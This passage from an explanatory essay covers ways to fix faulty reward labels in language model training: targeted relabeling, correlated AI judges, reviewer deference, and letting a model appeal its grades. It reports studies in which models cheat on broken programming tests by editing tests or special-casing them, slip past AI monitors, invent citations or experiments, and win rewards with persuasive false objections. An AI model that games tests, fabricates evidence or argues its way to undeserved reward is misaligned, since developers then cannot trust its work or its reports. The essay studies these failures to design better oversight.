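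With human labels for a targeted 6% of HH-RLHF, accuracy on the test pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. With human labels for a targeted 7% of the summary pairs, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. When 6% of the pairs were labeled, each targeted label improved accuracy 15.9 times as much as a label on a randomly chosen pair on HH-RLHF, and 5.3 times as much on the summaries.

However, the "human" labels in this experiment were the ones already in the datasets, after a reward model had flipped 25% of them in HH-RLHF and 20% in the summaries. Nobody relabelled anything for the experiment. The researchers used the flipped labels because both datasets contain many mistakes, and models trained on those labels performed better. But because a reward model had helped to produce them, the labels were probably more consistent than a paid annotator's would be on the same difficult pairs. The results are good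 evidence that targeting finds labels that conflict with a consistent standard, but they don't show that real reviewers would reach 90%.

A further test started with labels from GPT-4o mini, a weaker model, and corrected 5% of HH-RLHF over five rounds. When the researchers counted each corrected label once and kept the doubtful labels in the training set, accuracy rose only from 75.0% to 75.8%. It reached 87.7% when they counted each corrected label four times and left out many of the doubtful ones. Returning a few corrections to a large set of faulty labels may hardly change the reward model, even if every correction is right.

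### A second label or a new example

The money for a second label could instead buy a first label for a new item. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis studied this choice in *Get Another Label?* (2008), when services such as Mechanical Turk had just made imperfect labels cheap. They found that when unlabelled items also have a cost, even labelling everything several times can bring a considerable advantage. Relabelling a carefully chosen set of items was generally better.

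The earlier measure J gives a rough idea of when to collect more reward labels on the same item and when to label new items. If labels are right 80% of the time and the errors are random, J is 0.6, and a comparison is worth 0.6², or 0.36, of a perfect one for detecting a slight preference. The majority of three such labels is right 89.6% of the time, which raises J to about 0.79 and the comparison's worth to 0.63. Using the three labels on separate items gives a total of 1.08, so labeling new items is better if the items are free. Three labels per item are better when preparing an item costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a label.

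A developer can generate two chatbot answers for almost nothing, so labeling new pairs is usually better than relabeling old ones if the errors are random. A clinical case that a doctor has to write, or a report that takes an AI agent hours to research, can easily cost more than 1.7 labels. The calculation also leaves out bias, which new pairs don't remove and a second label removes only if it comes from someone who doesn't share it.

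*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives a reason to check labels rather than just collect more of them. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to its starting set hardly improved the reward model. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 290,000 pairs from its checked collection beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. People fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs in that collection, and software checked the rest. The human checking still took fewer than 20 annotators about nine months, at ten seconds to five minutes per pair.

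### Combining several reviewers

If three independent graders are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. All three are right in 51.2% of cases, and exactly two are right in another 38.4%. With eleven such graders, the majority vote would be right nearly 99% of the time.

Shared errors limit how much adding graders can help. Suppose a soothing tone fools every grader on 10% of the pairs, and each grader is independently right on 89% of the rest. Each grader is then right 80% of the time overall, while a majority vote of three is right 87% of the time and a majority vote of eleven 90%. Adding more graders with the same weakness cannot raise accuracy above 90%.

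AI judges share a lot of errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. A standard formula converts that into a number of independent judges:

effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

At the same correlation, a hundred judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an even lower figure, about two independent votes from nine judges, with almost no benefit from adding judges beyond the fifth. Weighting the votes differently can't recover information that the judges don't have. A pharmacist or a program that looks up the drug interaction adds more than a tenth language model.

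The developer must also decide how many reviewers have to approve an answer. Suppose each of three independent reviewers accepts 10% of bad answers and rejects 20% of good ones.

| Rule | Bad answers accepted | Good answers rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 10% | 20% | 0.70 |
| All three must pass | 0.1% | 48.8% | 0.51 |
| Two of three must pass | 2.8% | 10.4% | 0.87 |
| Any one is enough | 27.1% | 0.8% | 0.72 |

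Requiring every check to pass nearly eliminates false positives, but rejects almost half of the good answers. Accepting an answer that passes any check rejects very few good answers, but lets through many more bad ones. The strict rule makes sense if the model could learn to exploit false positives. But the model also learns less from hard questions under this rule. If it gets two of eight answers right, the strict rule rejects both correct answers about 24% of the time, compared with 4% for a single check.

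Real checks are not independent, so the strict rule removes far fewer false positives than it would if they were. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026), three inexpensive AI judges marked 1,000 proofs that human experts had already graded. The experts had failed 659 proofs, of which the judges wrongly passed 63, 120 and 183. If the judges' mistakes had been independent, all three would have passed about three of the same bad proofs, but they passed 45.

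Requiring all three to pass still reduced false positives from 107 under majority vote to 45, but it raised false negatives from 30 to 76. The two rules agreed with the experts about equally often. Grayzel had predicted that the strict rule would outperform majority vote on a fresh set of 600 proofs, but it did not. The same trade-off appeared again on that set and on a second benchmark, so a developer's choice of rule should depend on which error does more harm.

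Another option is to keep only the labels on which all graders agree. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes buying three human judgments per pair and discarding pairs with less than 70% agreement. Two out of three is 67%, so this keeps only unanimous pairs. With three independent graders who are each right 80% of the time, 52% of the pairs survive, and about 98% of their labels are right. The surviving pairs will mostly be easy ones, and the filter doesn't remove a bias that all three graders share.

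### Whether reviewers should see the first verdict

A reviewer who sees the first verdict may defer to it. Suppose a reviewer is right 90% of the time when judging independently, but adopts the first verdict without thinking in 30% of cases. If 38 of 100 first labels were wrong, the review leaves about 18 errors, compared with 10 if the reviewer had judged every case independently. If only 5 were wrong, it leaves between 8 and 9, slightly fewer than 10, because deferring also keeps correct labels that the reviewer might have changed.

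Deference also makes the first graders seem more accurate to the developer than they are. In the first case, a blind reviewer would disagree with about 40 labels and the deferential one with about 28. Reviewers should therefore record their own verdict before they see the first one. Their batch should also include some undisputed items, since reviewers who know that every label is disputed may look for reasons to reverse them.

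If the two verdicts differ, the reviewer should see the first grader's reasons. A grader who chose the drier warfarin answer, for example, may have cited a drug reference that the reviewer didn't know about. The reviewer can then change their verdict, and the developer keeps both versions. If reviewers usually move towards the first grader's verdict without any new evidence, they are probably deferring.

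Grayzel used a second review to find out who was right when the AI judges and the human experts disagreed. The strict rule had produced 121 disagreements. GPT-5.5, a stronger model than any of the judges, regraded 40 of the disputed proofs without seeing either verdict. Its grade matched the human's in 22 cases and the AI judges' in 18.

| Disputed proofs | Sample | Sided with the human | Sided with the judges |
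|---|---|---|---|
| Judges passed, human failed | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Judges failed, human passed | 15 | 7 | 8 |
| Total | 40 | 22 | 18 |

Coin flips would have given about 20 of the 40 verdicts to each side. The sample also contains a larger share of the wrongly passed proofs than of the wrongly failed ones, and correcting for that lowers the human's share from 55% to about 52%. These verdicts give no good reason to replace the human grades with the judges', or to trust the human grades completely.

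Many of the disputes came from the grading standard. The experts marked from 0 to 7, with 6 as the pass mark, but the judges were told to give only 0, 1, 6 or 7. Of the 45 proofs that the judges wrongly passed, 32 had a human grade of 4 or 5. A judge who thought such a proof was mostly right had to round it down to 1 or up to a pass. In other cases, the verdict depended on whether a proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it. A third reviewer can break the tie, but a rule about citing theorems would settle every such dispute.

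### Experiments on repairing labels

In 2024, Yeh, Tao and colleagues, in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, checked the human labels in HH-RLHF against the votes of eight reward models. Unlike the reward models Wang and colleagues used, these had not been trained specifically on the dataset under review. None of the eight agreed with the human label on 7% of the pairs, and only one to three agreed on another 19%.

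Three people then reread 160 pairs and explained their choices. They could mark both responses as good or both as bad. Among the pairs where no reward model agreed with the original label and the three people also disagreed with it, 64% of the labels were plain mistakes. In another 18%, both responses were harmful, irrelevant or wrong, so flipping the label would reward a different bad response.

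The researchers used these findings to clean the whole dataset automatically, flipping the labels that no reward model supported. In the harmlessness data, they removed pairs with little support, because these often paired two bad answers. They kept the other disagreements, many of which seemed to reflect real differences in taste. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4o judged that a model trained on the cleaned data did at least as well as one trained on the original data 77% of the time.

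That is encouraging, but the 77% includes ties, and the judge was another AI model that may favor the same kinds of responses as the reward models. The paper also reports that accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 72% to 83%. This comparison is weak because the models were scored on different test sets, and the cleaning had changed the labels in one of them. Labels should be easier to predict after the surprising ones have been removed or flipped.

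Later work separates finding a suspicious label from deciding what to do with it. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) compares 13 cleaning methods, some of which remove suspicious labels and some of which flip them. The AI company Cohere trained its reward model for *Command A* (2025) in two stages, first on about 4 million lower-quality comparisons relabeled by several reward models, then on about 350,000 better ones. When those models' label contradicted a human one, Cohere moved the comparison to the first stage instead of removing it, so that it would probably have less influence on the final model.

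Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, repaired a different kind of data, the demonstrations (example answers) that a model learns to imitate. They deliberately started with bad demonstrations, written by small models or by people with only a minute or two per answer. A larger model trained on half of the demonstrations wrote new answers to the questions in the other half, so that it couldn't repeat mistakes it had memorised. An unreliable reviewer compared each new answer with the old one, and the researchers kept whichever one the reviewer preferred. They replaced at most 15% of the answers per round and then retrained the model from scratch.

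This worked better than training the model directly on preferences from the same sort of comparisons, which often brought little improvement. One hurried person had explained "random forest", a machine learning method, as a forest missing from maps, and a reviewer replaced this with a correct explanation. When the researchers replaced answers without any review, the model got worse, so even an unreliable reviewer helped.

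Ye and colleagues say that the data improve as long as the reviewer picks the better answer more than half the time. This is true if the new answers are as good as the old ones. Suppose 60% of the old answers and 40% of the new ones are right, independently of each other. When exactly one of the two is right, it is the old one 69% of the time, so a reviewer who is right less often than that makes the data worse. As with reward labels, the reviewer has to be right more often than the existing answers on the cases under review.

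### Testing the whole process

A developer can run a trial to find out whether its own review is worth the money. It collects first labels for a large set of questions and assigns each question at random to review or no review. It randomises whole questions rather than individual labels because one faulty entry in an answer key can affect many labels. The developer trains one reward model on the reviewed half and another on the unreviewed half, then uses each to train a copy of the same language model. Several training runs per half would show how much the results vary by chance.

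Experts who took no part in the review then label a separate set of answers, without knowing which model wrote them or how it was trained. Using the reviewers' labels as the test would favour the reviewed half even if the review had only imposed the reviewers' tastes. The experts should report false positives and false negatives separately. Some test answers should also appear in warm and dry versions with the same content, to show whether the review reduced or increased the bias.

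The test has to be fairly large. Suppose one reward model is right on 75% of the test pairs and the other on 78%, and exactly one of them is right on 15% of the pairs. The developer then needs about 1,300 expert-labelled pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $5 per label, that costs $6,500 with one expert per pair, or $19,500 with three.

The review itself is often the larger expense. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* estimates that a comparison costs $2 to $5 with three human annotators and about a tenth of that with an AI judge. These figures are rough and unsourced, but at those rates a three-person review of 5,000 comparisons would cost $10,000 to $25,000. AI review can cost much less than the guide estimates. In May 2026, Grayzel paid about 0.2 cents per proof for the cheapest judge and 16 cents for Claude Opus 4.7, and found the cheapest judge no worse at pass-or-fail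 decisions. However, each judge could compare the proof with a reference solution, and many reward labels don't have one.

Because of these costs, the trial needs a third group, in which the developer spends the review money on new, unreviewed labels. The reviewed group may do better than the unreviewed one but worse than this third group. Zhu and Kang showed that correcting faulty database questions can improve a model, but not whether it was the best use of the reviewers' time.

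Reviewers also have to finish before training starts, because correcting a label doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. TinyV checks each answer before the training program uses the reward, and Ye and colleagues retrain after every round. Either approach would be expensive with a human review that takes weeks. The trial should therefore give reviewers the same deadline they would have in normal use, and exclude late corrections. The developer can save those for the next training run, or pay for another run if the error is dangerous enough.

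A trial that randomises only questions won't detect whether the original graders become careless because they expect someone else to catch their mistakes. Liu and colleagues treat effort as something annotators choose in response to incentives, and a review could change that choice in either direction. If graders are wrong 10% of the time and a review removes half of their errors without adding any, 5% of the labels are still wrong. But if expecting a review makes the graders wrong 20% of the time, the same review leaves 10% wrong, and the developer has paid for a review that didn't lower the error rate.

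To measure whether graders are less careful when they expect a review, the developer should randomly split them into two groups. It could tell one group that a reviewer will check all its labels and the other that nobody will, and keep both promises. Questions with known answers, mixed into both groups' work, would show how accurate the labels were before any review. If the group that expects a review does worse, the developer could review an unpredictable 10% of each grader's labels and use the results to decide who gets later work, so that careless labels hurt a grader's chances even when a reviewer corrects them.

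## Hearing objections from the model being trained

Most reviewers in the previous section had to work out which labels were wrong. The model being trained could sometimes tell them. In the earlier exam question about warfarin, for example, the verifier gives the answer "acetaminophen" a 0 because the key lists only "paracetamol". Before using that grade, the training program could show the model the key and ask whether it objects. If the model replied that these are two names for one drug, a reviewer could look them up and change the reward to 1.

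The main argument for letting the model object is that it can often point to the fact or step its answer depends on, so the reviewer doesn't have to find it. The model can also respond to every label, whereas the users who might complain never see the labels. There would be many wrong labels to object to, at least in mathematics, where Xu and colleagues found that 38.5% of the answers one verifier rejected were correct.

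The argument against hearing the model's objections is that rewarding successful objections makes them more common, whether or not they are true. Suppose the model had answered "ibuprofen" and defended it by citing a reassuring guideline that doesn't exist. If the reviewer believes it, training reinforces both the dangerous answer and the habit of inventing guidelines, because the reward depends only on whether the objection succeeded. The damage depends on how easily reviewers can be persuaded.

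### Judges that give way

AI judges often give in to wrong arguments. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions in areas such as logic, medicine and common sense. They picked questions on which two models disagreed and challenged one model with the other's answer. One of the two answers was always correct, and about half the time it was the challenged model's.

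The researchers presented the challenge in several ways. In one version, a user replied to the model's answer with the challenger's full reasoning. In another, the model saw its own answer next to the challenger's and had to choose the more accurate one.

If a judge accepts a share y of correct objections and a share d of wrong ones, hearing objections reduces errors only if the share of all objections that are correct is above d / (y + d). The last column of the table applies this formula to the average results.

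| How the judge met the challenge | Right answers abandoned | Correct challenges accepted | Share of challenges that must be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers side by side | 31% | 56% | 36% |
| Full reasoning, as a reply | 45% | 66% | 41% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 43% | 65% | 40% |
| "The answer should be C." | 76% | 93% | 45% |
| The bare answer, in neutral wording | 16% | 32% | 34% |

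Judges abandoned right answers about a third less often when they saw both answers side by side, but they also accepted fewer correct challenges. GPT-4o mini abandoned more right answers in this format, so a developer should test its own judge before relying on side-by-side comparison.

The most worrying result, in the fourth row, is that a flat assertion with no reasons was far more persuasive than a page of argument. Part of the difference from the last row may come from the instructions, because the neutral version also told the model to consider its earlier analysis. Reasons still had some effect. When Kim and Khashabi had another model score the arguments in 319 disagreements, the rebuttals that succeeded scored slightly higher on average than the answers they replaced, and those that failed scored lower.

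The models in this study are now old, and each was defending its own answer, so a judge reviewing someone else's grade might behave differently. Still, a developer can avoid the worst case with little effort by giving the judge both positions as unsigned texts in a new session, instead of letting the model argue with the judge.

### Training a judge to hold its ground

A judge can also learn to resist bad arguments. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, trained models to do this by having them argue with themselves. The model answers a question, then argues against that answer in a separate context, without seeing the answer key. Back in its first role, it rules on whether the opposing answer is right and gives a final answer. The training program rewards a correct first answer, a correct ruling and a correct final answer. It deducts the same number of points for abandoning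 a right answer as for rejecting a correct challenge and staying wrong.

One of the models, Qwen3-8B, abandoned a right answer on 10.3% of all questions before training and 1.0% after. When the researchers required a ruling but didn't reward the model for getting it right, the figure was 2.9%, so most of the improvement came from rewarding the answer given after the challenge. Training the model only to answer questions correctly didn't help (13.9%).

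Training also made the model more likely to hold its position, whether or not it was right. Abbasloo and Cheng measured this in a larger test with 17 challengers. When Qwen3-8B was right and the challenger wrong, the rate at which it held its position rose from 53% to 89%. When the challenger was right and the model wrong, the rate at which it yielded fell from 84% to 53%. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many objections are correct.

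| 100 objections | Judge | Errors corrected | Right verdicts spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 correct, 70 wrong | Before training | 25 | 33 |
| 30 correct, 70 wrong | After training | 16 | 8 |
| 70 correct, 30 wrong | Before training | 59 | 14 |
| 70 correct, 30 wrong | After training | 37 | 3 |

At these rates, the trained judge is better than the untrained one only if fewer than about 54% of objections are correct. Its resistance to objections is therefore useful to a developer who expects mostly frivolous ones. If a simple filter has already removed those, that resistance causes more errors than it prevents.

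The training made the model better at judging when to keep its position, not just more likely to keep it. The researchers divided the odds that the model kept its position when that position was right by the odds that it did so when the position was wrong. A model that ignored the arguments would have a ratio of 1. Qwen3-8B's ratio rose from 6.0 to 9.1. The ratio also improved against nearly all of the outside challengers, including some stronger than Qwen3-8B.

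There are two reasons to be careful about using such a judge for appeals. Nobody had trained those challengers to beat the judge, whereas a model rewarded for successful objections would be learning to do so. The method also needs an answer key, and if the key is wrong, the judge is rewarded for dismissing the objection that would have exposed the mistake.

### Training the objections themselves

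Researchers have begun to train models to object in academic peer review, where authors write rebuttals to referees' criticisms. Authors have good reason to want help with rebuttals. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites an analysis of a large machine learning conference in which about 56% of papers whose scores rose after the rebuttal were accepted, compared with roughly 10% of those whose scores stayed the same. However, a higher score does not show that the referee's criticism was wrong.

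In *Dancing in Chains*, He, Lyu and Fung (2026) trained a model called RebuttalAgent to infer what a referee believes, choose a strategy and write a reply. In its main version, the model scored its own replies during reinforcement learning, partly for persuasiveness. They also built a separate judge that imitates human ratings, and trained another version to get high scores from that judge.

| Version | Score from the learned judge | Score from human raters |
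|---|---|---|
| Rewarded by its own scores | 9.42 | 9.57 |
| Rewarded by the learned judge | 9.45 | 8.96 |
| Rewarded by GPT-4.1 | 9.35 | 9.59 |

Of the three versions, the one trained on the learned judge scored highest with that judge and lowest with human evaluators. The human test covered only 100 comments, but this is the expected result of optimising hard against an imperfect judge. A developer who used an AI reviewer to decide objections would face the same problem, and would not notice it from the reviewer's verdicts.

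The human raters also judged how good the replies were, not whether their claims were true, and a reply that reports an experiment sounds more convincing than one that doesn't. One reply that He and colleagues present as a success answers a referee's question about a design choice by stating that "we have conducted additional experiments varying the sampling strategy", and describes the results. The model had the paper and the review but no means of running an experiment, so it probably made the experiments up. The researchers had tried to prevent this by removing comments that called for new experiments from the training data.

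Models that haven't had this training don't object reliably either. *Defend* (2026) found that prompted commercial models failed to identify the faulty parts of a review or to rebut them with correct, consistent facts. They did much better when given explicit cues about what was wrong and how to respond. This makes it less safe to assume that a model will know why its grade is wrong, although showing a review's faults is harder than spotting that two names refer to the same drug.

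### Human reviewers and fast arguments

Having a human review the model's objections doesn't easily solve the problem, because the model may be more persuasive than a person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI models and people argue for policy positions in written conversations. The people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared in advance and earned bonuses for doing well. The AI still moved participants' agreement 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

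The AI did no better than the coached debaters when the researchers made it write at human length and speed. Its normal replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. With the limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

The most important finding for appeals is that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. People's feeling that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it told them was false. A reviewer with five minutes to check a page of claims about drug interactions would have much the same trouble detecting falsehoods.

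These were opinions about policy, with no answer key. A pharmacist checking a drug fact should be harder to mislead than a member of the public discussing politics. Most of the change in opinion had faded when the researchers contacted people again months later, but that helps little in an appeal, because the reviewer decides straight away and the label goes into training. The results support a strict word limit on objections. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that even the restricted AI was about as persuasive as a well-coached champion, so a word limit alone won't make a false objection harmless.

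### The price of objecting

A developer can discourage weak objections by penalizing failed ones. The rule given earlier for a model that challenges undeserved rewards applies here too: if a success earns 1 point and a failure loses c points, objecting raises the model's expected reward only when the chance of success is above c / (1 + c). An objection succeeds when the reviewer agrees with it, and a reviewer may distrust a correct objection because the fact is obscure or contradicts common practice. A large penalty therefore also deters correct objections that the reviewer is likely to reject.

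Suppose a model could make 100 objections of each of four kinds:

- Correct and easy to confirm, such as the two names for paracetamol. Reviewers accept 90%.
- Correct but unfamiliar, such as a rare interaction that most reviewers have never heard of. Reviewers accept 30%.
- Wrong but persuasive. Reviewers accept 45%.
- Wrong and weak. Reviewers accept 10%.

| Cost of a failed objection | Chance of success needed | Objections the model makes | Errors corrected | Right grades spoiled |
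|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0% | All four kinds | 120 | 55 |
| 0.25 | 20% | All but the weak ones | 120 | 45 |
| 0.6 | 37.5% | Easy ones and persuasive wrong ones | 90 | 45 |
| 1 | 50% | Easy ones only | 90 | 0 |

Raising the cost from 0.25 to 0.6 makes the process strictly worse. It deters the unfamiliar but correct objections and leaves the persuasive false ones, because reviewers accept the false ones more often. A cost of 1 deters both, so the process finds only mistakes that a reviewer would recognise at once.

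The penalty for a failed objection also has to rise if training makes the model better at arguing false cases. If the model learns to win 60% of them, a penalty of 1 no longer deters it, and only a penalty above 1.5 would. The calculation also assumes that the model can estimate its chances of winning. An overconfident model will object too often whatever the penalty, at least until training corrects it.

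A better penalty would depend on whether the objection is true. The developer could have experts recheck a random tenth of the objections that reviewers accepted, and penalise the model heavily for any that turn out to be false. Because only one in ten is checked, the penalty would have to exceed 10 points to outweigh the 1 point gained from each accepted objection. Unfamiliar but correct objections would pass this check, so the developer could keep the ordinary penalty for rejected objections low. This works only if the experts are better judges than the reviewers, and such a large penalty would be unfair when the experts fail to recognise a correct objection.

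### A flag that earns nothing

The developer can avoid rewarding persuasion by giving the model a way to report a problem without gaining anything if the report succeeds. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested something close to this by altering the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. No honest solution could pass, so any pass was a sign of cheating, such as editing the tests or writing code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected value.

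On one set of realistic tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time and o3 49%. The researchers then told the models that if they found an error in the task, they could end the attempt by submitting a flag asking for human help. GPT-5's cheating fell to 9% and o3's to 12%. The flag had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Much of the cheating by GPT-5 and o3 seems to have happened because they had no other way to finish a task they could tell was broken.

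That is the best evidence here that a model can sometimes recognise a faulty grader. But every task in the experiment was broken, so every flag was justified. On the original, unbroken tasks, Zhong and colleagues found that offering the flag reduced performance relatively little, which suggests that false flags weren't very common. They also tested finished models rather than models in training.

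Training could remove the habit of flagging broken tasks. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a broken task. Two cheat and pass, five fail honestly, and one flags the problem and gets no reward. Under the group formula used earlier, each cheating attempt gets a weight of +1.73, and the flag gets −0.58, the same as a failure. The model learns to cheat instead of flagging. To prevent this, the developer has to hold the whole group out of training when one attempt raises a flag. If a reviewer confirms the problem, the developer has to drop the task, so that none of the eight attempts changes the model.

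Dropping a task without reward also has a drawback, since the model might learn to flag difficult questions to avoid failing them. So if a reviewer rejects a flag, the training program should count the attempt as failed. The developer can track how often reviewers confirm flags, and add deliberately broken tasks to measure how many faults the model misses.

A flag of this kind could expose undeserved good grades, which an ordinary appeal can't do because a party that wants a better grade never reports one that is too high. A model that gains nothing either way might report that a test is too easy to pass, though it is unknown whether models would do this reliably during training. Such reports would be most useful on complicated tasks, where AI monitors in the same study caught only 42% to 65% of the cheating.

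### Evidence a reviewer can check

If a developer does reward successful objections, it can restrict what they contain. The objection about paracetamol is safe to reward because it rests on one fact that anyone can look up. If an objection appeals to "current clinical consensus" instead, the reviewer can judge only its tone.

Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, applied a version of this rule when training another model to write rebuttals. The model could search a database of papers, and a program checked every reference in its rebuttal against the record of what it had retrieved. A single reference that didn't match lowered the whole rebuttal's score by a point. On the researchers' measure of invented citations, where −1 is the penalty for including one, the average score rose from −0.70 before training to 0.86 afterwards. Commercial models with the same search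 tool scored −0.70 or worse.

People preferred the trained model's rebuttals to those by the papers' authors 80% of the time, so the restriction didn't obviously make them less convincing. (The reported preference rates are all multiples of 5%, so there may have been as few as 20 comparisons per model.) But the program checked only that the model had found the paper it cited, not that the paper supported the claim. Another part of the reward favoured rebuttals that resembled the authors' own, whether or not the authors were right. A model could satisfy both by citing a real paper about warfarin for something the paper never says.

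A stricter rule would require a short quotation, which a program can match word for word against the source, and one sentence explaining why it makes the grade wrong. The reviewer then only has to judge whether the quotation supports that conclusion. This rule wouldn't suit every objection, because some grading errors can be shown only by running something, and *AI for Auto-Research* points out that rebuttal systems generally can't produce new experimental evidence. For code, the model could submit a test for the reviewer to run. For open-ended writing, there may be nothing to quote or run, and those objections are the hardest to hear safely.

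### An opponent who answers back

Debate adds a second model that argues for the original grade. If the objector invents a guideline, the second model gains by pointing out that it doesn't exist, so the reviewer doesn't have to find the fault alone.

Experiments with human judges suggest that hearing both sides helps. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had people argue over questions about long stories that the judges hadn't read. The judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, and 74% of the time after hearing from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half of the time. The single adviser is much like a model appealing its own grade.

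In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), human judges were right 88% of the time when they judged debates between AIs, compared with 60% without help. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate, whereas one would fear the opposite from a one-sided appeal. Presumably it is easier to be persuasive in a debate when the facts are on your side and your opponent can quote them.

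However, the conditions in these studies favoured debate. Each question had one right answer and one wrong one, so one debater was always defending the truth. When both answers are wrong, neither debater gains by saying so, just as in appeals over pairwise comparisons. The debaters could also show the judge passages from the story, so the results depend partly on the judge having evidence to check. The studies are also two or three years old, and judges might find it harder to follow the arguments of today's far more capable models.

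Debate also penalizes failed objections. If the winner gains a point and the loser loses one, a model should object only when it expects to win more than half the time. A developer who wants to hear unfamiliar objections could deduct fewer points for a failed objection than they award for a successful one, while still giving the opponent the full point for exposing a false claim. Both sides should have the same word limit, since the number of claims seems to matter a lot.

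### What laboratories offer their models

Anthropic has made the most explicit public commitments about disagreement from its models. In its 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave and why, Anthropic invites Claude to express disagreement through legitimate channels, such as raising concerns in a conversation or declining to take part in a task. Anthropic also says it will try to develop ways for Claude to flag disagreement with the company, and it has asked Claude models for feedback on the constitution.

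These commitments concern the norms Anthropic trains Claude on and how it treats the model. They could affect reward labels indirectly, since changing the norms may change the instructions that graders follow. But they don't include a promise to recheck a particular grade when the model objects to it, or to delay training until the recheck is done. A model might tell Anthropic that a principle is badly worded and still have no way to report that an answer key lists only one name for paracetamol.
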